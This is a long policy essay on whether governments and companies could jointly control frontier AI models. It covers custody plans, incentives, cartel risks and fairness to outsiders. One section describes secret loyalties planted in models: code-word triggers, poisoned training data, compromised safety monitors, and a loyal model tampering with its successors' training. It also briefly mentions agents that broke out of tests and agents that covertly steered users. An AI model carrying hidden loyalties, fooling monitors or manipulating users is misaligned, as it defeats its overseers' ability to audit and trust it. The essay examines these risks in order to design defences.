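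The simplest rule would reserve the model's use for AI research to the joint project and give every member the results. This would be difficult to enforce because AI research consists largely of programming and data analysis, and members will want the model for those tasks anyway. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to check whether somebody is training a new model than to check that nobody is using an existing one for forbidden research. Monitoring how much members use the model might help more than monitoring what they use it for. A hospital doesn't need 30,000 agents working around the clock, so the consortium could cap the number of agents per account and question anybody who wanted more.

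Research agents would also work inside the joint project, and the members would have trouble supervising them. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week on its most-used internal platform, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that those 50 represent at most about 0.0001% of the activity. Nine governments could hire more readers, but they would still rely mainly on one AI to watch another.

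### A successor that secretly favours one member

Suppose Arden's laboratory wanted the next model to serve Arden. The other members would probably block an open instruction to do so, but they might miss a hidden one. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026) defines a secret loyalty as a tendency to advance a particular actor's interests that someone has deliberately given a model without telling its operators, auditors or users. A narrow loyalty might make the model insert a flaw into a program when given a code word. A broad one would make it look for chances to help Arden in everything it did. Researchers have produced narrow loyalties in experiments, but whether current methods can produce broad ones is still an open question.

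Lamerton and Roger (2026), whose work the agenda describes, trained small open models to favour someone under specific conditions. Auditors who could only question the models failed to tell them from normal ones. Asking the models directly never worked, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind of loyalty to look for. Planting such behaviour may take little material. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite a finding by Anthropic researchers that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models with up to 13 billion weights.

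Each kind of audit can find some things and miss others.

| Method | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the training data | Obvious propaganda, and files that nobody declared | Harmless-looking examples that pass on a trait, or poison split between stages of training |
| Questioning the model | Open political bias, and favouritism towards an actor the auditors thought to test | Anything behind a secret trigger, or a model that recognises the test |
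| Examining the weights | Signs that the model gives one actor special weight in its choices | Narrow triggers, and the difference between loyalty and ordinary knowledge |
| Monitoring the model in use | Large or repeated harmful acts | Small, subtle favours, or anything a compromised monitor ignores |

The last weakness is serious for a consortium whose host also supplies the monitors. The agenda reports that 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a safety filter while barely affecting its other results. Each member should therefore bring a monitor that it built or bought separately.

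A consortium has an advantage over an ordinary company because it knows most of the parties that might plant a hidden loyalty in the model. Auditors could give the model the same trade dispute hundreds of times, swapping the names of Arden, Brisa and Corran, to see whether its advice changed. That would be a good test for a loyalty that affects the model's advice generally, but nearly useless for one that appears only in response to a code word. A code word of twelve random lower-case letters would have about 10¹⁷ possibilities, and trying them all at a million per second would take some 3,000 years.

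Repeating parts of the training run would also help by showing whether the laboratory had used the data and code that the members approved, but it wouldn't show whether the approved data had been poisoned.

If a secret loyalty in one model goes undetected, it could outlast the laboratory's contract. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes a scenario in which a secretly loyal model does AI research and tampers with the training of later models so that they share its loyalty. The model might also sway the people who vote. In 86% of cases in a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people chose the option that their AI agent was secretly promoting. The members would do well to keep an older model that they trust and use it, rather than the newest one, to help judge a successor.

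They could also measure how good their auditors are. American airport security projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays to see how many they catch, and Pistillo and colleagues want similar tests for the people who review AI agents. A consortium could have one team plant a loyalty to Corran in a test copy and leave the others to find it. Suppose the auditors find 30% of such plants, and the members think there is a 10% chance that Arden's laboratory has planted a real one. After a clean audit, that chance falls only to

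$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.7}{0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9} \approx 7\%$$

With auditors that weak, the members would have good reason to keep the new model away from their ministries and armies for a while, whatever the audit found.

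## Why would companies and governments give up sole control?

Every design for shared custody requires someone to hand over a model they could have kept. A few companies own the most capable models, so a consortium would have to persuade or force them to join. It would also have to win over governments that would rather see one of their own companies stay ahead.

### What a company would lose

Under MacAskill's plan for Forethought, the leading laboratories would become contractors with no vote on prices or release dates, and they could no longer train their own frontier models.

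Giving up sole control would be hard to explain to investors. ThePrint reported in mid-2026 that OpenAI had filed preliminary paperwork to go public, following Anthropic and SpaceX. People who buy these shares are paying for the profits from future models. Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026) describes OpenAI's commitment to Stargate, a plan for 10 gigawatts of computing power with about $500 billion of associated investment. That investment makes sense only if the company can sell what the computers produce. Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, also requires a shareholder vote before a company disposes of nearly everything it owns. Once outsiders own the shares, a chief executive can't agree to shared custody with a few governments on their own.

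Custody would also cause delays. OpenAI chose to stop training and evaluating its most capable models in September to work on safety, and says the pause came at "a real competitive cost". Governments voting on each release would probably cause more delays, and the best open models are only three to seven months behind.

However, sole control is worth less than it used to be. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that after the June freeze, Anthropic had to negotiate the return of its models without established rules. OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners to avoid the same treatment. A company that expects more such interventions might prefer fixed rules agreed among several governments to one government's discretion.

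### What might persuade a company

MacAskill would have the project fund much larger training runs, partly to attract companies. He expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade and thinks it might be politically difficult to invest that much in one project. The Blueprint projects a far lower cost of $6.6 billion for 2028, which would reach about $38 billion in 2030 if it grew 2.4 times a year. The richest companies could cover that without public money, since four of them planned to spend about $725 billion on infrastructure in 2026 alone. They might badly need public money for a $1 trillion run, but governments would struggle to provide it.

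Help with electricity and permits may be a better offer. Governments can commission power plants, waive environmental restrictions and promise to buy chips years ahead. But they would have to withhold this help from companies that refused shared custody, and a government that wants to beat China is unlikely to do that.

Liability cover has worked as an incentive before. In 1957 the US Congress capped the damages from a nuclear accident at $560 million and promised $500 million of that in public money, because private companies wouldn't build reactors without cover. A consortium could similarly pay for disasters caused by models in its custody. For now this would be worth little to developers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the incidents the leading laboratories have disclosed didn't cause damage above $1 billion or widespread deaths. Cover would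 also give developers less reason to be careful, so the consortium would have to inspect them more closely.

Government security would help companies too, but a company can get that from its own government without giving up any control.

Companies would gain most from protection against rivals, because open models nearly as capable as the leading ones are cheaper to run. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, says in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many safety concerns are genuine but that OpenAI and Anthropic don't have "huge moats" against competitors. A ban on frontier training outside the project would provide that protection to the companies the project hires.

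The companies left out would fight shared custody, and they have already obstructed a much milder plan. The White House drafted an order to create a regulator run jointly with industry, but 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* reports that the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. The three are now setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Meta and Nvidia object that this body would shield the three largest laboratories from smaller competitors, an objection that would be much stronger against a legal monopoly.

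Governments could also compel companies to share control. On 18 November, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released proposals that would let the state order an immediate shutdown of a dangerous model and cap the use of AI to build its own successors (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). Several bills in Congress would create ways to suspend dangerous systems, but none had become law by late November (Tam, *United States*). These measures would let a government shut down a model, but the company would keep the weights, the profits and control over every other decision. They might still make shared custody easier to accept, because a company that must already obey one government's shutdown order gives up less by letting others share that power.

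### What the heads of the laboratories ask for

Sam Altman briefed OpenAI's staff in the week of 13 October. Of his three endgames, he reportedly favoured the international inspection agency, which would also monitor the world's use of computing power. His second choice was apparently the merged laboratory, which he called the "Demis plan" after Hassabis. Infobae says that OpenAI means to decide within a year which path to formally support. According to Inc. Russia, which relays the same report by The Information, Altman also complained that hardly any of the proposed "speed limits" on AI development were workable, and said that OpenAI must not lose ground to its rivals.

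His preference is understandable, since an inspector would let OpenAI keep its models and its share sale. The company's leaders were more open to a joint project when they had less to lose. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reported in 2023 that they had suggested major governments could launch a global project, or developers could agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

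OpenAI's post of 30 November 2026 keeps the limits but leaves out the project, so companies would go on competing below a ceiling on how much smarter than people AI may become. The ceiling could rise as safety methods improve, and any developer would have to prove its safeguards adequate before passing each threshold. The proposal would measure progress mainly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has published its own scores.

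Hassabis is associated with the merged laboratory, but in July he asked the US government for a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Laboratories would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry.

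According to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency that could block a model release outright, and he has urged a coordinated pause. His company's draft bill is more cautious and would let only the Commerce Department seek a halt, and only from a federal judge. The department would have to show a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

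All three men want outside testing and an American-led body to set standards. Their current proposals would all let the companies keep their weights. This doesn't prove they would refuse shared custody, but a government that wanted it would have to push for much more than any of them is offering.

### What might persuade Washington

MacAskill gives the United States several reasons to join. The other members would pay part of the cost. Foreign researchers and the best American ones might be more willing to work on a project that one country didn't dominate. Allies would agree to supply the project first with their newest chips and chipmaking machines, and not to supply countries that broke the rules.

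The savings look small at today's prices. If countries in good standing get their 10% of shares free, the United States would pay about 58% of the bill and save less than half a billion dollars on a $1.1 billion training run. The chip promises are worth more, but Washington already gets much of what they offer through export controls. The Netherlands, for example, doesn't let the Dutch company ASML sell its most advanced chipmaking machines to China.

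He also lists threats the allies could make. The June cut-off gave them a motive to use whatever leverage they have, but most of the threats look weak.

| Threat | How credible it looks |
|---|---|
| Withhold chips or chipmaking machines | The strongest, since only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. But installed machines would keep working, ASML uses American parts, and Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips, isn't a founder |
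| Supply China instead | Weak, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection against China |
| Close their markets to American AI | Plausible for the EU as a whole, but Germany and the Netherlands can't set trade policy alone, and their own businesses would lose the tools |
| Forbid their citizens to work on American projects | Weak, because many of the researchers already live in California |
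| Build a rival project | Slow and expensive, though more convincing if the work had already started |
| Attack data centres or go to war | Not credible from an ally |

MacAskill concedes that many of these threats are far from likely today. He argues, reasonably, that governments would behave differently if they believed that AGI was close and that they might lose all influence over the future. He also suggests that the threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would keep control of most decisions. But this only works if the allies ask for little, because an ally that wanted a real veto over the model would need a credible threat.

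American policy currently leans against shared custody. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a committee of independent directors, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The accord is voluntary, and Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

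### The talks with China

After Trump met President Xi in Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that they had not decided which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Trump opposed going further. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year to a year and a half, and said some people thought it was two.

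In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that a human should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said this wouldn't affect the competition between the two countries. The US government had tightened its chip export rules again three days before the meeting. So far the two governments have agreed only on measures that don't require either to give up a model.

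Xi says that AI shouldn't be a "solo performance by a single country", and the shared models he proposed to the BRICS+ countries would be open source. Openness suits a country that is behind because it denies the leader a monopoly and wins foreign users. China could also use any American model it helped to make public. MacAskill's plan offers China much less. China would have to stop its own frontier training, depend on chips that the United States can withhold, and accept an American majority. It would probably ask for a veto and as many key shares as the United States.

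China might still prefer a guaranteed share to losing the race. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. A government that meant this would have some reason to discuss joint control, but China could also say it without committing to anything.

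### A leader's arithmetic

A small model with invented numbers helps to show what would change a leader's mind. Suppose the prize for having the best AI is worth 1 and the prize for coming second is worth 0. The leading country has a 50% chance of keeping its lead alone, so going alone is worth 0.5. A joint project with all its allies would succeed 90% of the time, but the leader would own only 52% of it. Joining is therefore worth

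$$0.52 \times 0.9 = 0.468$$

and the leader narrowly prefers to stay out. More generally, it should join if its share times the project's chance of success is greater than its own chance alone. With these numbers it would need a share of 55.6%, or a joint project that succeeded 96% of the time. Several other changes could also tip the choice.

| What changes | Alone | Joint | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
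| Nothing | 0.500 | 0.468 | Alone |
| Rivals catch up, and the chance alone falls to 45% | 0.450 | 0.468 | Joint |
| The joint project is slow, and its chance falls to 80% | 0.500 | 0.416 | Alone |
| The work costs a tenth of the prize, and the leader pays 58% of the joint bill | 0.400 | 0.410 | Joint |
| Racing alone adds a 5% risk of a disaster as bad as the prize is good | 0.450 | 0.468 | Joint |
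| The leader values 52% of the prize at 72% of the whole | 0.500 | 0.648 | Joint |
| The leader is far ahead, with an 80% chance alone | 0.800 | 0.468 | Alone |

How much the leader values half the gains, compared with all of them, has the largest effect in favour of joining. If AI made everybody much richer, a country might be nearly as happy with half. But a government that mainly wants military superiority over its rivals would see half as a defeat. MacAskill's voting rules are meant to help by giving America a majority on ordinary decisions, which makes a 52% share feel more like sole control, but they also give the other members less control.

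For a government that believes it has a lead of one to two years (the last row), even a joint project that was certain to succeed would be worth only 0.52. The best time to propose sharing is therefore when the lead looks narrow, and the three-to-seven-month lag of open models is a better argument for sharing than any threat the allies can make. A narrow lead also helps with China.

Suppose the United States has a 50% chance of winning alone, China has a 30% chance, and there is a 20% chance that an accident or a war stops anyone from winning. If a joint project had a 90% chance of success, the United States would accept a share of at least 55.6%, and China would accept at least 33.3%. That leaves 11% for everybody else, so a deal is possible. But if the Americans put their own chances at 80% and the Chinese put theirs at 40%, they would want 88.9% and 44.4%, which add up to more than the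 whole project. Each side's confidence would block a deal that might benefit both, and honest shared measurements of each other's models could do more to make a deal possible than a better treaty.

MacAskill's plan has 23% of the joint project for sale, which is too little to satisfy OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together. A laboratory with a 20% chance of winning alone would want about 22%, so the plan could satisfy only one such laboratory. The project would have to pay the others generously for their work or force them to join.

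### Leaving the models with companies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a rival answer in 2025, called open global investment. One or more companies would develop AGI under rules set by their host government, and people, pension funds and governments all over the world would buy their shares. A foreign government could own perhaps up to 20%. The host would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special taxes on it or force foreigners to sell. The company would spread its data centres over several countries so that no government could easily take them all.

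Bostrom's main argument for his model is that it is feasible. It resembles how companies already work, and it relies on property rights, which courts and investors understand, instead of an untested treaty. Rich and powerful people everywhere would lose money if a government seized the company, so they would have a reason to defend it. Rival countries could share the profits instead of only resenting them. He also argues that the model would be fairer than a purely American government project, which would exclude about 96% of the world's population from ownership. The share sales that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing would move both companies closer to his model.

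But owning shares gives investors much less control than shared custody would. The company would hold readable weights, and its engineers could change the model without asking shareholders. If the host government ordered it to cut off foreign users, as the United States did in June, a Brazilian pension fund could not stop the order, and its shares would lose value. Bostrom acknowledges that a host might restrict exports of the most capable systems for military reasons, and that rivals would probably continue their own projects. He accepts this because he thinks a national project or a privately held company would give other countries even less.

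The promises are also hard to enforce, because a later government can break them when the stakes are highest. Foreigners might not be able to buy large shareholdings either. An American committee reviews foreign investments for national security risks, and it would be unlikely to let a Chinese state fund buy 20% of OpenAI. Even where anyone can buy shares, poor countries would have almost no say, because richer buyers can get more votes and Bostrom's example includes shares with 1,000 votes each that might go to founders.

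He mentions one addition that would move his plan towards shared custody, a mechanism that would let several parties jointly disable the critical hardware. A company could sell stock to investors worldwide and give key shares to a few governments. This would cost its investors much less than a joint project, but the lock would have to work as well as the consortium's would need to in order to stop the company or its host from using the model secretly.

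### What shocks have done

Governments have rarely shared control of something valuable in calm times, but a crisis doesn't guarantee that they will. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Within a year they had set up a direct communications link and signed a treaty with Britain against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, but both kept their weapons. India's nuclear test in 1974 led exporters to coordinate their controls through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments adopted conventions on warning each other of nuclear accidents and helping afterwards, but they kept their reactors.

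Reactions to the shocks of 2026 have been similar. Hassabis, who had already spent months building support for a standards body, told Axios that the June freeze was "a bit of a wake-up call" that showed why one was needed. After AI agents broke out of their tests over the summer, companies signed the accord, and Washington and Beijing agreed on their incident channel. Warnings and inspections are quick to arrange because they let owners keep the dangerous technology.

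The shock of the Second World War led France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg to agree in 1951 to put their coal and steel industries, which had armed Germany, under a common authority. West Germany gave up less than it seemed to, because an international body was already allocating the output of its main industrial region, the Ruhr. Sharing control let it rejoin its neighbours as an equal. By analogy, an American company that expected its government to take over its models, or a country that expected to lose the race to build the most capable ones, would find joint custody much easier to accept than a company or country confident of staying ahead.

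Having a plan ready also mattered. Jean Monnet, who ran France's economic planning, had already drafted the coal and steel scheme when the foreign minister, Robert Schuman, needed a proposal on Germany for a meeting with the Americans and the British in May 1950. MacAskill similarly says he is working out his plan in detail now in case an event suddenly changes what political leaders will consider.

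## Would joint custody be a cartel of powerful states?

If a consortium won over the leading companies and governments, its members would control most of the best AI in the world. Critics could reasonably call it a cartel, a group of suppliers who limit supply and keep competitors out instead of competing with each other. The charge combines three complaints: a few states would decide who gets the most capable models, set the terms, and stop everyone else from building their own.

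- **Monopoly.** Members could charge high prices or offer poor service because customers would have nowhere else to go.
- **Domination.** Members could threaten to cut other countries off, or use the model against them, even if they gave access away for nothing.
- **Collusion.** Member governments could help each other watch or silence their own citizens.

Joint custody alone would give its members little cartel power. If three states held one model together while other developers sold similar ones, a hospital that disliked the states' terms could buy elsewhere. The cartel objection becomes serious when the members also keep others from training models, and the plans differ a lot on that.

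| Plan | Could others still build a frontier model? |
|---|---|
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | No, because of a worldwide ban |
| Intelsat for AGI (MacAskill) | Members need permission, and other countries that try it lose all AI-related trade |
| Allied partnership (Belfield) | Yes in law, but the partnership gets the newest chips first |
| Blueprint and Building CERN for AI | Yes, since both projects are meant to compete with existing laboratories |

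MacAskill can't answer the cartel charge just by dropping the ban, because he argues in his note for Forethought that most of the gains from a joint project come from a monopoly on AGI and from stopping the leading country from becoming a dictatorship.

### The case for the charge

MacAskill tells American readers that his plan would let their country "entrench its dominance in AI". He admits that his choice of nine founding countries is unrepresentative and unjust. They have about 770 million people, or 9% of the world's population, and would own 67% of the shares. Only members would have the right to buy frontier chips, so a country that stayed outside might be unable to run a large model of its own even if it kept every rule.

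Joint custody is partly meant to keep others from building frontier AI. In the online discussion of Hadshar and MacAskill's paper on Intelsat, one commenter argues that bringing many countries into a project removes their incentive to develop frontier AI themselves and perhaps publish it.

Competition from cheap models limits what the leading companies can charge. The Brussels Times column *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* compares DeepSeek's V4 Flash, at $0.14 per million input tokens, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at $5. The models aren't equally good, but a customer with a simple task can pay about 36 times less. If a treaty stopped DeepSeek from training better models, that pressure on prices would gradually weaken. The columnist also suspects that the American proposals to slow AI down would freeze the race while the US still leads.

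Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) warn about central control over chips in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They fear that companies could capture a powerful regulator, and that concentrated power could entrench inequality, suppress dissent and lead to bad economic decisions. They add that a joint project could reduce global growth if few people were able to build on its models. The 19 authors include Belfield, Brundage and Bengio, who have all suggested joint projects, though not every author agrees with every claim in the paper.

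### The nuclear precedent

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, openly divides its members into two classes. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may have nuclear weapons because they tested one before 1967. All other members accept inspections and promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

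The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states still have their weapons. India, which never signed the treaty, objected from the start to its separate rules for nuclear and non-nuclear states, and after India's nuclear tests in 1998 the senior Indian politician Jaswant Singh called the system "nuclear apartheid". Pakistan and Israel also stayed out and built bombs, and North Korea joined and then left.

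Even so, nearly every country without nuclear weapons has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, but there are nine today. The treaty is only part of the explanation, because American protection also gave countries such as Japan and West Germany less reason to want a bomb. An unfair treaty can still leave its weaker members safer, because their neighbours also give up the weapon.

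Countries that agreed to forgo advanced AI would give up more than those that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons. A country without nuclear weapons can still run power stations and hospitals much as a nuclear power does, but a country without its own advanced AI might depend on the members of the custody arrangement for much of its economy.

The terms of MacAskill's draft treaty are interim, and members must replace them within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was also temporary at first, with a 25-year term, but its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, and the countries without nuclear weapons gave up their best chance to bargain. MacAskill's draft gives non-members no part in writing the permanent terms, and by then the members would have AGI.

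### What outsiders would get

MacAskill's main reply is that countries outside the founding group would share the gains. Those in good standing would hold 10% of the equity, half divided equally among them and half according to population.

| Country | Share of the project | Income per year | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 0.066% | $66 million | $1.14 |
| India | 1.0% | $1 billion | $0.69 |
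| Iceland | 0.027% | $27 million | $69 |
| United States | 52% | $52 billion | $150 |

The United States would have to pay for its shares, while the outsiders presumably wouldn't. If AI took over much of the world's work, the profits might be a hundred times larger, and $114 a year would matter to many Kenyans. But Kenya would also be a customer, and would probably gain more from low prices than from a tiny share of the profits from high prices.

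It is also doubtful that outsiders could make the members keep any of their promises.

- **Good standing.** A two-thirds majority of votes decides which countries have it, and MacAskill doesn't specify what happens if a vote fails. If a country needs the vote to gain the status, the United States could keep it out alone. If it takes a vote to remove the status, the United States could protect a friend that had broken the rules. Countries must also avoid "aggressive action" against members, which could be stretched to cover a ban on mineral exports.
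- **Cheap access.** MacAskill offers outsiders cheap access in his summary, but his draft treaty doesn't mention a discount.
- **Open membership.** Two thirds of the votes can keep an applicant out, and even if governments bought every share on sale, the nine founders could still outvote the rest of the world on any decision.
- **Sovereignty.** The members themselves would enforce their promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, and a country that thought they had broken it would have no court to go to.

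Self-interest might still lead the members to share benefits with outsiders for a while. MacAskill wants outsiders to benefit so that they have less reason to steal the weights or race ahead unsafely, and the members would keep sharing as long as outsiders could do either. But outsiders would lose bargaining power as the project's lead grew, and a country that had agreed not to train its own models would have few threats left to make.

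### Partners who agree too well

MacAskill argues that a coalition of democracies would guard against dictatorship because each government would worry about the others gaining too much power, and few democratic leaders want to become autocrats. This is a good argument that one member is unlikely to seize the model, but it doesn't cover cases in which the members' interests coincide.

Intelligence agencies have already shown how that can happen. In 2015, a British tribunal ruled that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had breached human rights law by receiving communications that its American counterpart had collected in bulk, because the public hadn't known what safeguards applied. The breach lasted until December 2014, when the government disclosed some of the rules during the case. Both countries are in the group of five intelligence partners among MacAskill's founders.

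A journalist in Arden who loses access to one company's model can switch to another's today. If Arden and its partners ran the only good model, an agreement among their interior ministries could shut her out everywhere. The draft treaty includes a promise not to use AI to persecute people, but again provides no court to enforce it. Sastry and colleagues recommend that any law controlling computing power protect whistle-blowers and provide for independent inspectors, and a consortium would need both.

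### Who was inside in 2026

The G7 leaders met in Évian, France, days after the United States cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models. They discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Euronext reports that President Macron of France argued nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment. The leaders didn't agree on a joint declaration about access, but Macron said several democratic powers would start building a cooperation platform, according to Newswav's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards*.

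Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis reportedly urged the leaders to form an American-led coalition to shape the world's AI rules. Capacity's *Tech titans caution G7* (2026) adds that Amodei also wanted limits on the chip trade that would exclude China. Such a trusted-partners scheme would invite the complaint about domination and provide no shared custody, because the United States would choose its partners and could drop them.

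A different group of countries launched the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists the leaders of 20 countries, including Kenya, South Africa and Singapore, and the president of the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France aren't on the list. *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) also counts France among the absentees, with Japan and India. France later backed similar aims in its own Paris Call of 9 November, which names the September statement among the efforts that helped prepare for it.

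Only four of MacAskill's nine founders (Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands) were on the September list. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, names six countries that signed the November declaration, of which only Canada and the Netherlands are among the nine. So the governments most willing to accept international rules are mostly not the ones that would run his project.

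China presents itself as the open alternative. In 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization that any country could join, and The Brussels Times dates its founding to 29 July 2026. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September that "exclusive small circles" force countries to pick sides, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). His criticism applies to MacAskill's founding group, but open membership doesn't give members control over a model. China has publicly offered other countries open models and common rules, but not joint control of a closed model.

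Poorer countries have mostly been left out of these arrangements. In 2024, a UN advisory body found that 118 countries, mainly in the global South, belonged to none of seven leading AI governance initiatives outside the UN. After India hosted the AI summit in February 2026, the Mint commentary *With China and the US locked in an AI race* dismissed the summit's declaration as empty and urged countries such as India, Brazil and Canada to act without waiting for the two superpowers. The September statement at least says that stronger oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

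### Why cartels break up

Economists expect cartels to be unstable, because each member can gain by secretly breaking the agreement. Suppose n members share a monopoly's profit equally. A member that cheats takes the whole profit until the others notice, and after that the agreement collapses and nobody earns anything. If one period is the time it takes to notice, and a member values the next period's profit at δ times this period's, staying honest pays when

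$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\delta} \geq 1, \quad \text{which means} \quad \delta \geq 1-\frac{1}{n}$$

The table shows how much a member must value a dollar of profit one year from now for honesty to pay.

| | Others notice after a month | Others notice after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 members | 1 cent | 67 cents |
| 9 members | 24 cents | 89 cents |

Quick detection therefore makes the agreement much easier to keep, while adding members makes it harder. The model also assumes that the cheater suffers when the others stop cooperating. A government that expected a secret training run to give it a decisive lead wouldn't care whether the agreement collapsed.

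A 2006 research review by the economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow found that cartels lasted about five years on average, though some lasted decades and others less than a year. Cheating broke up some, but new competitors and changing market conditions were bigger problems. OPEC, the oil exporters' group, faced both cheating and new competitors in the early 1980s. Saudi Arabia cut its production by more than half to hold up the price, while other members exceeded their quotas and new fields opened outside the group. Saudi Arabia gave up in late 1985, and within months the price had fallen by more than half. Intelsat's monopoly also ended when its largest member licensed rivals.

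When an oil cartel breaks up, customers pay less. The same might happen if an AI consortium broke up, but several governments with skilled researchers and knowledge of the project's methods would start racing each other. A cheating member would probably train its model hastily and without inspectors, and might then publish the weights. A cartel would sell less than competitors would, which might appeal to people worried about misuse, but if it wanted profits it would turn away the customers who pay least, who wouldn't necessarily be the most dangerous.

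High prices would also make a consortium less stable by increasing the reward for cheating and for building a rival. Sastry and colleagues similarly argue that countries that can't buy chips have more reason to smuggle them and to build their own supply chain. That would leave the members with less influence over those countries. Cheap and dependable access for outsiders is therefore safer as well as fairer, and the safety benefit is a stronger reason to expect such access than the members' promises.

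### Would a UN body be fairer?

MacAskill thinks a project led by the UN would be more legitimate than his own and more likely to include China, which would lower the risk of a race or a war. He still prefers his own because he thinks it is more feasible, makes fewer concessions to authoritarian governments and is less likely to get stuck in the Security Council.

How representative the UN is depends on which body decides. In the General Assembly, each of the 193 members has one vote. The 129 smallest, enough for a two-thirds majority, have only about 8% of the world's people, close to the 9% who live in MacAskill's founding countries. But a small country there has a vote and can join with others to block a decision. In the Security Council, the five countries with a veto are the same five that may have nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

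A UN-run model also looks very unlikely at present. President Trump told the UN that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" over AI. The Irish Times reports that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a framework convention like the one on climate change. Governments adopted that convention in 1992, but the first binding limits on emissions took effect only in 2005. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch likewise objects that negotiating a global agreement on AI would take years while the companies carried on. He says governments could start by enforcing existing laws.

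A consortium could gain some of the UN's legitimacy without giving the UN control of the model. An outside court, rather than the members, could decide which countries are in good standing. Outsiders could also hold part of the key, so that unlocking the model took, for example, six of the nine founders and one of three outside holders, perhaps chosen by regional groups of countries. If the members cut off a country unfairly, all three outside holders could refuse to renew the key, and the members would lose the service too. If each outside holder were unreachable on 10% of days, independently of the others, all three would be unreachable on about one day in a thousand.

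The members would need to win over only one of the three outsiders. Requiring two of the three to agree would make that harder, but it would add about ten days of downtime a year. Either rule would work only if the model ran on protected chips and no member had a spare copy. The founders would probably resist both rules because each would give outsiders a real veto.
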